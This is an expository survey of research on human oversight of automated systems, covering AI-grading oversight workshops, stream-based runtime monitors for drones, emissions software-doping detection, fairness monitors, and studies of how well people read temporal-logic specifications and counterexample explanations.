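People who start to oversee AI may not know what their job is, unlike reactor crews and navigators, whose jobs are settled. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with a total of 12 participants from computer science and psychology, all with grading experience. Each participant had 20 minutes to check the grades that OpenAI's o4-mini had given to student answers on two exercises, with 41 answers per exercise.

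Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the results. They soon found this inefficient, and some described the work as frustrating, boring or useless. After reflection, they preferred to check only a subset, such as answers given no points or full points, or students who might fail because of an AI error. One participant had a better experience than the rest by focusing on preventing such failures.

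Faas and colleagues identified four needs from the discussions: to understand one's role, to understand the AI, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with colleagues and the AI. The groups then built paper prototypes that included confidence scores, highlighted the decisive parts of answers, and sorted the answers so that an overseer could start "where they need me most". Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each grade because it encouraged overseers to regrade everything. One wanted overseers to ask the AI for a new evaluation rather than correct grades themselves. This gives up some direct control, which Sterz and colleagues would count as causal power, in exchange for a clearer role.

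The team combined these findings with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve design considerations, which they offer as points for reflection, not rules. Several conflict. For example, a chatbot with a human name might make the job less lonely but might also bias the overseer. The workshops did not measure whether any prototype helped people catch more errors, and some ideas could backfire. If overseers start with the grades in which the AI has the lowest confidence, they may never reach the mistakes it made with high confidence.

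### Can more information make oversight worse?

Adding a display can make a system harder to oversee. An extra alarm may prevent a nurse from hearing a more important one, and a wall of separate gauges leaves the operator to work out how they relate. Faas and colleagues point out that even feedback can do harm. An overseer who sees a count of all the tests they have not rechecked may feel overwhelmed or go back to grading everything.

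However, a display simplified by leaving information out can mislead an overseer who assumes it is complete. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which people estimated the chances of various failures from a diagram of possible causes. They tended to ignore causes missing from the diagram, even when told to consider them, and technical experts made the same mistake as novices. In a study by Smith, people with a deliberately incomplete decision diagram did worse than people with no diagram at all.

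The amount of information a display shows probably matters less than the work it leaves for the overseer. The sloping line in the reservoir display is an extra element, but it saves the overseer a calculation. In the nuclear simulator, both of the newer displays added graphics but appeared to impose less workload than the traditional panels. A transcript of everything an agent considered would add work, because the overseer would have to find the one consideration that mattered.

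Users' preferences can't establish how much a display should show. Smallman and St. John use the term "naive realism" for the tendency of users and designers to prefer highly realistic displays despite performing poorly with them. The mismatch was milder in the aviation study, where participants gave the new display much better ratings but made decisions no more accurately with it.

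## What can a monitor tell an overseer while the system runs?

Even with a good display, an overseer has to notice when something goes wrong. A runtime monitor can do part of this work by checking the running system against a specification and reporting any violations.

Engineers can generate such a monitor from its specification. In RTLola, a specification language developed in Saarbrücken, they write equations and software turns these into a monitor. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, start with a drone that must not hit a fixed obstacle such as a tree. The drone's latitude and longitude arrive as input streams, which are sequences of readings. From these the monitor computes output streams, here the distance *d* to the obstacle and whether the drone is getting closer. A trigger defines when to raise the alarm:

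$$d_t<0.1\ \land\ d_t\le d_{t-1}$$

If this holds for the latest reading and the one before it, the operator gets the message "Too close to the intruder".

Because the second comparison includes equality, a drone hovering beside the tree also sets off the alarm. *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* (2026) gives nearly the same specification with a strict "less than", so the hovering drone causes no alarm. Either version could be right, and choosing between them is a matter of validation. The tutorial also describes a version that requires the approach to last five seconds, which should prevent a single noisy GPS reading from raising an alarm.

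Before the monitor runs, RTLola's software rejects equations in which two streams each depend on the other's current value, and it calculates how many past values the monitor must store. The drone monitor must store only the previous distance. An interpreter can then run the specification directly, or a compiler can translate it into program code or a hardware circuit.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

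Formulas in linear temporal logic describe runs that go on forever, but a monitor has only the part that has happened so far, so it needs a third verdict besides true and false. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) analyses a three-valued logic in which a formula is true once every possible continuation of the run satisfies it, false once none does, and inconclusive otherwise.

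| Rule | When can a monitor confirm it? | When can a monitor report a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| The car never passes a signalling bus | never | as soon as the car passes one |
| The car eventually reaches its destination | on arrival | never |
| The car reaches its destination within an hour | on arrival within the hour | when the hour is up |
| The drone reaches its destination and leaves it infinitely often | never | never |

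The drone rule comes from *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019), as an example of something no monitor can check.

Many safety rules are like the one about the bus. If the monitor has reported nothing, the overseer can conclude only that the car has not passed a signalling bus so far. It could still do so in the next second. When a report arrives, the car is already passing the bus. To warn the overseer beforehand, an engineer has to write a stricter rule that fails earlier, such as one that forbids the car to start moving while the signals are on.

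Despite these limits, monitoring avoids the main obstacle to full verification. The model checker that ran out of memory on the Ipump had to cover every state the modelled pump could reach. A monitor follows only the run that happens, and the pump produces that run, so nobody has to model the pump. Engineers can therefore monitor software that is too large to verify or that its manufacturer keeps secret.

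Monitors can also check the assumptions behind a proof. The repaired school-bus design was safe only if the car's sensors never erred. A proof about the model can't establish that, but a monitor can compare two sensors during the drive and report when they disagree.

### Monitors on unmanned aircraft

*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) specifies a check of this kind for Volocopter, a German manufacturer of electric multi-rotor aircraft. Many aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, but an attacker can fake the broadcasts, so the monitor compares them with data from a second sensor.

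Another specification requires the aircraft to stay inside a geofence, a polygon on the map that marks where it may fly. Using mainly the aircraft's position, the monitor calculates the distance to each side of the polygon and estimates the time until the aircraft crosses it, so it can warn the remote pilot before a violation. The team ran this monitor in the ground station. The project ended with a test flight in which the monitor reported to the remote pilot's ground control station.

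Before a flight test, a monitor had to work on recorded logs, with a simulated aircraft, and on the aircraft's own hardware. Not every monitor reached a flight test. The team changed only the software that connected the monitor to its surroundings, because changing the specification would have invalidated the earlier checks. A compiled monitor can run on its own chip, with a guarantee that it does not interfere with the aircraft's normal operation.

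Some specifications delay alarms to avoid unnecessary ones. An example specification in the same paper averages the altitude over the last minute and notifies the operator if the average exceeds 300. This ignores brief fluctuations, but if the aircraft jumped from 280 to 400, the operator would not be notified for about ten seconds.

Monitors traditionally notify the operator with a line of text. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Visualization of Stream-based Monitoring Data*, argue that this is often not enough, because the operator must also grasp the situation quickly and decide what to do. Their prototype shows a drone's path as a series of markers, coloured by battery charge. The monitor leaves out any marker that would overlap the previous one, unless the charge has changed noticeably, and it can stop a routine marker from covering a critical one. To show a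 GPS failure, the team added a halo to the drone's estimated position and made the markers more frequent.

They report that the display helped them understand complicated situations quickly, but they are the people who built it. They also call for more research on which visualisations work best. Neither this study nor the Volocopter one measured whether pilots noticed problems sooner or responded better.

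### Catching a car that cheats on its test

The aircraft monitors compare a single run with fixed limits, but some misbehaviour is visible only across several runs. For more than ten years, manufacturers equipped millions of diesel cars with illegal software that turned off the emission cleaning outside the official test. This was easy because regulators relied on one precisely defined test. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a typical case of software doping, the hiding of functions in software that work against the user's interest.

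The European emissions test of the time prescribed the car's speed on a test stand for each of 1,180 seconds. A car that isn't rigged to pass the test should produce similar emissions on a similar speed profile, and robust cleanness makes this expectation precise. It assumes a contract that specifies the standard inputs (here, the official profile), how to measure the distance between two inputs and between two outputs, an input tolerance $\kappa_i$, and an output tolerance $\kappa_o$.

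Take a standard input *i* with output *o*, and any other input *i′* with output *o′*. A system that always responds to the same input in the same way is robustly clean if, at every step *k*,

$$\bigl(d_{\mathrm{In}}(i[j],i'[j])\le\kappa_i\ \text{for all}\ j\le k\bigr)\ \Rightarrow\ d_{\mathrm{Out}}(o[k],o'[k])\le\kappa_o$$

As long as the new profile stays within $\kappa_i$ of the official one, the emissions must stay within $\kappa_o$ of the official result. Once the profile leaves that range, the rule no longer applies. For systems whose response can vary, the full definition sets two conditions on behaviour close to a standard input. The system must not show new behaviour, and it must not lose behaviour that it shows on the standard input.

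Robust cleanness is a hyperproperty because it compares several runs. But there are only one or two official test cycles, so software can attach them to each new run and check the part about new behaviour as an ordinary formula in signal temporal logic (STL), which handles quantities such as speed.

To find a violation, someone has to choose a speed profile that exposes it, and there are endlessly many possible profiles. Biewer and colleagues guide the search with a robustness value, which measures how far a run is from breaking the rule and becomes negative when the run breaks it. The program makes a small change to a profile and recalculates the value. If the value falls, it keeps the change. If the value rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where the constant β controls how often it accepts such increases. Without them, the search could get stuck at a profile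 whose value is lower than its neighbours' but not the lowest overall.

The search can take thousands of trials, far too many to drive, so the team recorded road trips with two Audi A6 diesels, logging speed, acceleration and nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions every second. They predicted the emissions at each moment of a new profile by averaging the emissions recorded at similar speeds and accelerations.

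The profile could deviate from the official one by up to 15 km/h. The output tolerance was the gap between the legal limits on the road and in the laboratory, which was 168 − 80 = 88 mg/km for the older car and 120 − 80 = 40 mg/km for the newer one.

| | Car from 2020 | Car from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted NOx on the official profile | 86 mg/km | 9 mg/km |
| Output tolerance | 88 mg/km | 40 mg/km |
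| Predicted NOx on the worst profile found | 182 mg/km | 11 mg/km |
| Robustness value | −8 | 38 |

The older car broke the rule, which set its limit at 174 mg/km (86 + 88). The paper gives 172 because it adds 88 to 84 instead of to its own estimate of 86. The newer car stayed far from a violation in 100 separate searches, although such searches can miss violations.

These figures are predictions, and the team left driving the two profiles with a real car to future work. The prediction for the official profile also comes from road data, so this experiment could not expose a car whose software detects laboratory tests and changes the car's behaviour during them. A violation also doesn't prove doping, since harder acceleration might raise emissions in a car without doping too.

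### Checking scores given to people

Biewer and colleagues use a similar comparison to support someone who oversees decisions about people. A more general rule, func-cleanness, replaces the two tolerances with a function *f* that says how much outputs may differ for a given distance between inputs. For a decision system P that gives every input exactly one output, the rule is

$$d_{\mathrm{Out}}(P(i),P(i'))\le f(d_{\mathrm{In}}(i,i'))$$

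Suppose *f*(0.1) = 0.2. The scores of two applicants who are 0.1 apart may then differ by at most 0.2, so the monitor flags the pair if their scores differ by 0.3.

An earlier fairness definition by Dwork and colleagues used a constant *L* in place of *f*, so two outputs could differ by at most *L* times the distance between their inputs. Biewer and colleagues use a made-up hiring system to show why this is too rigid. Two nearly identical candidates, 0.0045 apart, score 0.53 and 0.50, which they consider acceptable. Allowing this difference requires an *L* of about 6.7, which also allows scores to differ by 0.18 for candidates who are 0.031 apart, and they consider that unfair. A suitable *f* can allow the first difference and forbid the second.

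The main example is an imaginary university employee called Unica, who oversees the automated scoring of applicants to a PhD programme. The system scores each applicant on the rank of their last university, their grade average and a standardised test. Unica has to reject every applicant who scores below a threshold, unless she finds a problem with the score.

For each real applicant, Unica's monitor submits invented ones to the scoring system and uses the same guided search to find the counterpart with the smallest margin, $f(d_{\mathrm{In}})-d_{\mathrm{Out}}$. A monitor that only compared real applicants with each other would find unfair treatment of one person only if a suitable comparison person happened to apply. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta et al., 2025) proposes a monitor that works from real cases in this way and raises an alarm when similar past inputs led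 to dissimilar outputs. Unica's monitor works only if the system can score many invented applicants in the time available.

Unica sees the applicant's score, a fairness score, and the invented counterpart with its own score. The fairness score is the margin divided by the limit. For the pair above it is (0.2 − 0.3)/0.2 = −0.5, which means that the difference is one and a half times what *f* allows. Cases with no detected violation score between 0 and 1. Among 4,096 applicants, the monitor flags three:

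| Applicant | Score | Counterpart's score | What Unica concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | too low to continue | high enough to continue | They differ only in their universities, and the counterpart's ranks just below Alexa's. Mostly people of colour attend Alexa's university, so this may be racial discrimination. |
| John | average | much lower | John has a poor grade average and 13% on the test. Unica rejects him. |
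| Eugene | top | average | The score looks too high, but Eugene would continue either way. |

The monitor supplies the comparison, but Unica has to interpret it, because a negative fairness score does not show which of the two scores is wrong or whether there is a good reason for the difference. Race was not among the system's inputs, so Unica found the possible discrimination only by looking up who attends Alexa's university.

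Participants in Faas and colleagues' grading workshops wanted to check only some cases. This monitor could select those cases without relying on the AI's own confidence, so it might also catch errors the AI made with high confidence.

### What the fairness monitor can miss

The results depend on the distances and on *f*, and Biewer and colleagues call the choice of suitable ones an open research problem. They assign responsibility for it to developers, and also to authorities and certifiers who can enforce a good choice. Their own illustrative *f* lets the scores of two candidates who are 0.1 apart differ by up to 0.401, but allows a difference of only 0.221 for candidates who are 0.11 apart, so the limit is stricter for the less similar pair. This does no harm in a toy example, but an overseer who saw only the resulting fairness scores would find it hard to spot.

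A negative fairness score always means the formula was violated, but it doesn't always mean someone was treated unfairly, because the invented counterpart may be someone who could never exist. Biewer and colleagues accept such false alarms because they expect a competent overseer to recognise them, and because making too few comparisons would leave some unfair cases undetected. We don't know how much work checking them would create, since the three flags among 4,096 applicants come from an illustrative story rather than a measurement.

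Missed cases are harder to notice. A positive fairness score means only that the search found no violation before its time ran out. *Taming the AI Monster* (2024), a shorter account by Baum, Biewer and colleagues, warns that the tool should not give the impression that it has proved the system fair. If Unica reviewed only the flagged applicants, she would never look at the other 4,093.

Some kinds of unfairness do not violate the rule. It only limits how differently the system may treat similar people, so two very different applicants can receive the same score, even though Biewer and colleagues also count unjustified equal treatment of dissimilar cases as discrimination. The rule can also permit a small penalty for a whole group. If graduates of one university are at a distance of 0.1 from otherwise identical applicants and *f*(0.1) = 0.2, the system can deduct 0.15 from each graduate's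 score.

Detecting such a pattern requires statistics about groups. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present FairMon, an RTLola tool that plots these statistics live and marks violations with red bars. They applied it to data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether people will reoffend. FairMon compares how often COMPAS had rated people from different groups as high-risk, among those who did reoffend. The specification counts offences within two years of the screening, so it can take that long to find out whether a prediction was correct.

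The team also monitored the Google Play Store's content moderation in December 2025. Software made over 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. The team suspects a shortage of moderators fluent in some languages, but the plot does not show the cause.

No published study appears to have tested either fairness monitor with real overseers. Biewer and colleagues expect, based on psychological theory, that theirs will improve situation awareness and help people judge when to trust the system. They planned user studies in which people would make hiring decisions with and without the monitor. They also argue that the EU AI Act requires such a tool if it is the only way to ensure effective oversight. That argument needs evidence that overseers make better decisions with the tool.

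The closest study is *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), in which 70 people from both sides of algorithmic hiring used a fairness dashboard in sessions of about an hour. No validated test of people's mental models of fairness metrics existed, so the researchers devised their own. One task was to configure an ideal fairness policy, whereas Unica has to decide whether a particular person's score is wrong.

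## Can people read formal specifications correctly?

Monitors and model checkers take their specification as given, so somebody has to read it and check that it expresses what people want. Many researchers think formal specifications suit this purpose because they are short and precise. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) write that signal temporal logic (STL) is succinct but "maintains readability for humans". *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes temporal logics as "a compact and interpretable language" for requirements.

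People usually expect formal specifications to be readable because every symbol has a fixed meaning. In signal temporal logic (STL), *G* means "always" and *F* means "eventually", and a subscript gives the time window. For example, $G_{[2,3]}(v>5)$ means that *v* stays above 5 throughout the period between two and three time units from now. The many parameters of a neural network have no such fixed meanings.

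In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence that people can interpret specifications written in temporal logic. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this. Three cited relevant social science, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

### Judging a robot's plans

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test, using a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue agent has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Participants saw a starting position and a specification that the blue agent's plans had to satisfy. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

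A made-up specification shows why this is difficult:

$$F_{[0,25]}(\text{at the flag})\ \land\ F_{[0,25]}(\text{at home})$$

An agent that starts at home can satisfy this specification and still lose. It meets the requirement to be home within 25 steps before it even moves, so it can walk to the flag and stay there. This is easy to miss because the specification seems to require the agent to fetch the flag and be home within 25 steps, and the first plan that comes to mind wins.

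The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and people from formal-methods research groups. Each judged 30 specifications, some shown as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%, and answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

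The format made no significant difference, although participants tended to prefer the English text. Unfamiliar notation therefore can't fully explain the errors, because the English version translated every symbol. Complexity, measured by length and depth of nesting, had no significant effect either. However, all the specifications were fairly short (17 to 49 symbols), and there was a slight trend towards more errors on the complex ones.

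Participants were biased towards calling specifications valid, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. For an overseer, accepting an invalid specification is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one, because the invalid one permits an accident.

Participants' confidence was little help in spotting their mistakes. They were more confident when they were right, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 people most familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

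### Does working through examples help?

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tried a remedy from education research called active learning, in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. The team, which was from the same laboratory and also included Siu, recruited 55 people and gave each ten specifications for a similar game. The agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. This time participants had only two possible answers, valid and invalid.

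A control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The active-learning groups first had to draw paths that satisfied the specification, either three winning paths for "valid" or one losing path for "invalid". One of these groups also got feedback from a runtime monitor, which rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
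| Active learning without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Active learning with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Accuracy was 65% ± 15% overall and did not differ significantly between groups. The team excluded eight people who had given up, which left only 13 to 15 in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of ten percentage points. Even so, spending nearly twice as long produced little or no extra accuracy in a single session.

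The rise from 45% to 65% between the two experiments does not show that people had become better at the task. Participants in the first experiment had three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33%, and they beat chance by 12 points. Hurley and colleagues' participants had two, so guessing would give 50%, and they beat chance by 15 points. The formulas and the game also differed, so the remaining three-point gap is weak evidence of improvement.

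The paths that participants drew help explain their mistakes. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification, so some participants had misread it or ignored part of it. But participants who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it than those who correctly rejected it. They could draw good paths that followed the rules, but they did not find the bad path that the rules also allowed. One participant used a more promising strategy of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

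### Misreading a single formula

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied whether people can say what one short formula means, which is much easier than considering every possible plan. Before the study, two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's introduction to linear temporal logic (LTL) contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed.

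In a survey, students in a logic course got almost a quarter of their translations from short LTL formulas into English wrong, and 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before got 15% wrong. Translating English into formulas was harder, with error rates of 47% for students and 28% for researchers.

This formula misled several people in both groups:

$$\mathit{Red}\Rightarrow X(X(X(\mathit{Red})))$$

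*X* means "in the next state", so the formula means that if the red light is on in the first state, it is on in the fourth. It would need a *G* in front to cover the whole run and mean "whenever the red light is on, it is on again three states later". Four of the researchers missed this, although each saw only some of the questions. The mistake is natural, because an English rule that begins with "if" usually applies every time.

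This mistake could also be serious. An engineer might write "if the bus is signalling, the car is not passing" and forget the "always". A monitor would check the rule only at the first moment of the drive, and an overseer who mentally added the missing word would miss the problem.

Students also had trouble with "until." In one round, half of them thought "*x* until *y*" could hold even if *y* never happened. A reader could make the same mistake with the rule about a school bus with its lights stuck on.

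A later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected over 3,000 responses from four groups. Students who had taken a course on the subject described 16% of the formulas wrongly, compared with 48% for students who had been assigned a textbook but no lecture. Even respondents at a symposium on temporal logic got 20% of their descriptions and 34% of the formulas they wrote wrong.

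Researchers had found similar problems with Z, an older specification language. Siu and colleagues summarise work by Vinter and others, who tested computer scientists trained in Z. The participants often fell back on habits from everyday language. For example, they treated a rule as relevant because its wording matched the case in front of them, even when it didn't apply. If a specification mentioned real-world objects, they reasoned informally about the objects instead of following the logic. Years of experience predicted accuracy best. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly.

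Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer reported better results from students in a specification class, who were right about 89% of symbols, 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. The symbol questions mostly tested recognition, and accuracy fell as the questions required more reasoning.

### Are these tests fair?

Defenders of formal specifications can object that none of these experiments resembles an engineer's work. Participants in the STL experiments had one session to learn an invented game, and only 13 of 62 in the first experiment and 7 of 55 in the second rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. The LTL surveys used abstract formulas about coloured lights or a toy locomotive, and participants were not supposed to check their answers with software. Someone who has worked on the same system for years would probably do better, as the Z studies suggest.

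The results for experts are only mildly encouraging. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores in the first STL experiment (0.28), and the correlation was not significant in the second. Siu and colleagues point out that experts mostly construct rules and rarely practise looking for ways around them, and suggest that training in auditing might be more useful. Hurley and colleagues would like to test lawyers and forensic accountants. Neither team has reported such a test.

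In these experiments, winning the game stands in for aims that are much harder to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". If nobody has formalised such an aim, a model checker has nothing to compare the specification with, so a person has to judge it. Winning does have an exact definition, and a model checker could have settled every case, but the researchers needed that definition to mark the answers.

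The evidence therefore counts more against asking people to approve a specification by reading it than against formal specifications themselves. It also comes from few groups, and no comparable experiment seems to have tested experienced overseers on rules for their own system.

### Patterns and restricted English

One remedy is to give engineers ready-made templates, called specification patterns, so that they only have to fill in the events. In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019), 215 participants each formalised requirements using patterns, LTL or a language for querying streams of events. Those who used patterns were more often correct than the others, although more advanced users seemed to do equally well with patterns and the query language. This is good evidence that patterns help people write specifications, but it doesn't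 show that someone else will read the result correctly.

*Systematic adaptation and investigation of the understandability of a formal pattern language* (Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of how well people read HanforPL, a language of restricted English sentences that each have an exact meaning in logic. The researchers analysed answers from 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, who judged whether each of 68 timing diagrams satisfied a given sentence. People with no training in HanforPL got 75% right and those with some training got 79%, which was not a significant difference. Experience with formal logic was much more strongly related to correct answers, with a correlation of 0.65.

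Some phrases misled many readers:

| Phrase | What many readers assumed | What it means in HanforPL | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "once R becomes satisfied" | R can be true from the start | R must change from false to true | 11–17% |
| "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" | S must come later than R | S can also happen at the same time as R | 47% |
| "R holds after at most 2 seconds" | R need only hold briefly | R must stay true from then on | 53% |
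| "if R holds, then S holds as well" | S must not hold without R | S can hold without R | 64% |

Since these were yes-or-no questions, a score of 11–17% is far worse than guessing. Most readers gave the same wrong answer, so a team could discuss such a sentence at length without discovering the misunderstanding.

The language itself causes some of the errors. Because of an oversight, "after at most" requires a lasting effect in a plain sentence but only a brief one in a sentence that starts with "if". Readers were about 90% correct on the "if" version.

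Henkel and colleagues consider the overall result favourable because they deliberately chose difficult cases that rarely matter in industrial use. But a condition that is already true at the start is not very unusual. For example, a monitor might be switched on when the car is already standing behind a school bus with its lights flashing. In a second experiment, mainly with students, the team added words such as "persistently" and "immediately" to the patterns. This made several patterns much easier to understand but also introduced new, less serious ambiguities.

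Language designers can also prevent common mistakes. In Electrum, a specification language that uses the word "after" for *X*, students wrote "Red after (not Red)" as they would in English. Electrum accepted this because it silently inserted an "and" at the space. Greenman and colleagues changed the word to "next_state" for their students. The board that oversees the related language Alloy agreed to stop inserting "and" at ordinary spaces, so such formulas will produce an error message.

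Changes to layout have less support. *Human Factors of Formal Methods* (Spichkova, 2014) recommends simple changes such as numbering formulas. Numbering probably makes formulas easier to discuss, but neither indenting formulas nor showing them as trees improved accuracy in the capture-the-flag experiment.

### Judging example runs instead of formulas

People may not need to read the formula at all if software can show them what it allows. Take the requirement "the red light is on in exactly one state". Here are two attempts to formalise it:

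$$A:\ F(\mathit{red}\land X(G(\neg\mathit{red})))$$

$$B:\ \neg\mathit{red}\ \,U\,\ (\mathit{red}\land X(G(\neg\mathit{red})))$$

Formula A is true if at some point the light is on and then stays off forever, so it wrongly allows the light to flash several times first. Greenman and colleagues found this mistake in answers from both students and formal-methods researchers. Formula B correctly requires the light to be off before and after the one time it is on. Few people would notice the difference by reading the formulas, but anyone can see that a light that goes on, off, on and then off for good was on twice. That run satisfies A and violates B.

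*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool that uses this idea. A language model proposes several formulas for a requirement, and PICK adds variants that contain known misconceptions. It then finds runs that one candidate allows and another rules out, and a person accepts or rejects each run until one candidate or none remains. In a user study, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 13 judgements to choose among nine candidates and 8 to choose among three.

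These numbers measure effort, not whether people got the right formula. If all the candidates share a mistake, no run will distinguish between them on that point, so the mistake can go undetected. But the approach fits the experimental evidence well, because the software does the searching that Hurley and colleagues' participants found difficult, and people only have to judge whether one concrete run is acceptable.

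*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* proposes a similar method that needs no candidates from a language model. In its example, the user accepts a run in which a robot picks up a parcel and then delivers it, and rejects one in which it does both at once. The program builds a formula that fits these answers, looks for a different formula that also fits, and has the user judge a run that satisfies only one of them.

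People can also use temporal logic through an interface that hides its notation. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a user study in which participants with no training in logic asked about a software agent's behaviour using ASQ-IT, a tool that expressed their questions as temporal-logic queries. Participants could generally choose suitable queries and understand the output, although some struggled with the more complicated options. This is encouraging, but finding an example of a behaviour is easier than confirming that a specification rules it out.

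Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically showing people the runs that only just satisfy a specification, since these are most likely to reveal an unwanted loophole. The robustness value that guided the search for emissions violations could identify these runs, but the idea remains untested. Counterexamples from a model checker are also example runs, though long ones need to be explained too.

### Translation by language models

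Language models can translate between natural language and formal notation, but people still need to check the translations. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) investigates how non-experts could do this. A language model explains which part of the requirement corresponds to which part of the formula, and a separate tool draws the formula as a timeline.

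An explanation from the model that wrote the formula is a weak check, because a model that misinterpreted the requirement may repeat the error when explaining the formula. It may also describe the requirement even when the formula means something else. The timeline is more independent, since software computes it from the formula. But the explanation and the timeline can both have the same problems as restricted English and simplified pictures, and a fluent explanation may make people even more likely to approve what they see.

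User studies of such tools have mostly not tested whether people read specifications correctly. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated AI-written program specifications about as helpful for understanding a program as the reference versions. These ratings can't replace a comprehension test, because people in the capture-the-flag experiment preferred English text but were no more accurate with it. *PAT-Agent* (2025) measured performance as well as opinions, but its participants built formal models from English descriptions rather than checking finished ones.

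A proper test of these explanations would have to include subtly wrong formulas. If every formula is correct, a reader who approves everything will get a perfect score.

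## How can a verification result be explained to the person who relies on it?

A counterexample shows that something went wrong but often not why. A successful check looks simpler, but people can easily read too much into it.

### Finding the cause of a violation

Even a counterexample with four steps can leave the cause unclear. Suppose the imaginary car from the school-bus example also has a timer. If the agent has not answered "No" after 30 seconds, the car drives past the bus anyway. The bus signals the whole time, and the model checker returns this run:

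| Step | Another vehicle passes the bus | The agent answers "No" | The timer runs out | The car passes the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes |

The last row shows the violation, but the table doesn't separate the events that led to it from those that merely came before it. A reader who knows the design will rightly suspect the agent's "No", since that answer set the car moving. The obvious test is to ask what would have happened if the agent had answered "Yes", but this test fails to identify the "No" as a cause, because the timer would have run out and the car would still have passed the bus.

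The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of an "actual cause" that deals with this problem. In the later version that Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues (2022) adopt in *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations*, a set of events is an actual cause of an effect if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the effect both happened.
2. Changing the events makes the effect disappear. For this test, one may hold other variables at the values they had in the actual run.
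3. No smaller set of events meets the first two conditions.

Let *N* mean that the agent answers "No", *T* that the timer runs out and *P* that the car passes the bus. The design then comes down to two equations:

$$T=\neg N,\qquad P=N\lor T$$

In the actual run, *N* was true and *T* was false. Changing only *N* makes *T* true, so *P* stays true. But if we also hold *T* at false, as the second condition allows, *P* becomes false. The agent's answer is therefore an actual cause. The other vehicle is not, because it appears in neither equation. That vehicle may well have misled the agent, but the agent's reasons are not part of the model, so no analysis of the model will reveal them.

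This answer is more useful to an investigator than to a designer. If a designer made the car ignore "No", the car would still drive on after 30 seconds. The simple test gave the wrong answer about the cause, but it exposed this second fault.

### When the counterexample is a pair of runs

Causes are harder to find when a rule compares several runs, as the fairness rule for Unica's applicants does. Coenen and colleagues use a standard example from computer security, that secret inputs must not affect public outputs. In HyperLTL, a version of linear temporal logic for comparing runs, the rule is

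$$\forall\pi\,\forall\pi'.\ \Box(\mathit{in}_{\pi}\leftrightarrow\mathit{in}_{\pi'})\rightarrow\Box(\mathit{out}_{\pi}\leftrightarrow\mathit{out}_{\pi'})$$

Here *in* and *out* are the public input and output, and π and π′ stand for any two runs. If the public inputs are always the same in both runs, the public outputs must be too. A counterexample consists of two runs that break this rule together, although each may look perfectly normal by itself. For a small system with no public input in either run, the model checker returned this pair:

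| Step | Run A: secret input | Run A: public output | Run B: secret input | Run B: public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | on | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | off |
| 3 onwards | off | on | off | on |

The public outputs differ at step 2, so an attacker watching them can learn something about the secret. Run B has two secret inputs that might be responsible. Switching off only the first still leaves the runs different, because the second, which had no effect in the original run, now turns off the public output at step 3. As with the timer, the remedy is to hold that output at its original value. The two runs then agree, so the first secret input is an actual cause and the second is not. The real system could never produce this altered run B, but it gives the right answer about the run that did happen.

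The pair has another actual cause, the missing secret input at step 1 of run A. Switching it on would make run A behave like run B. A difference between two runs can usually be removed by changing either one, so an explanation of a hyperproperty violation will often contain matching causes in both runs.

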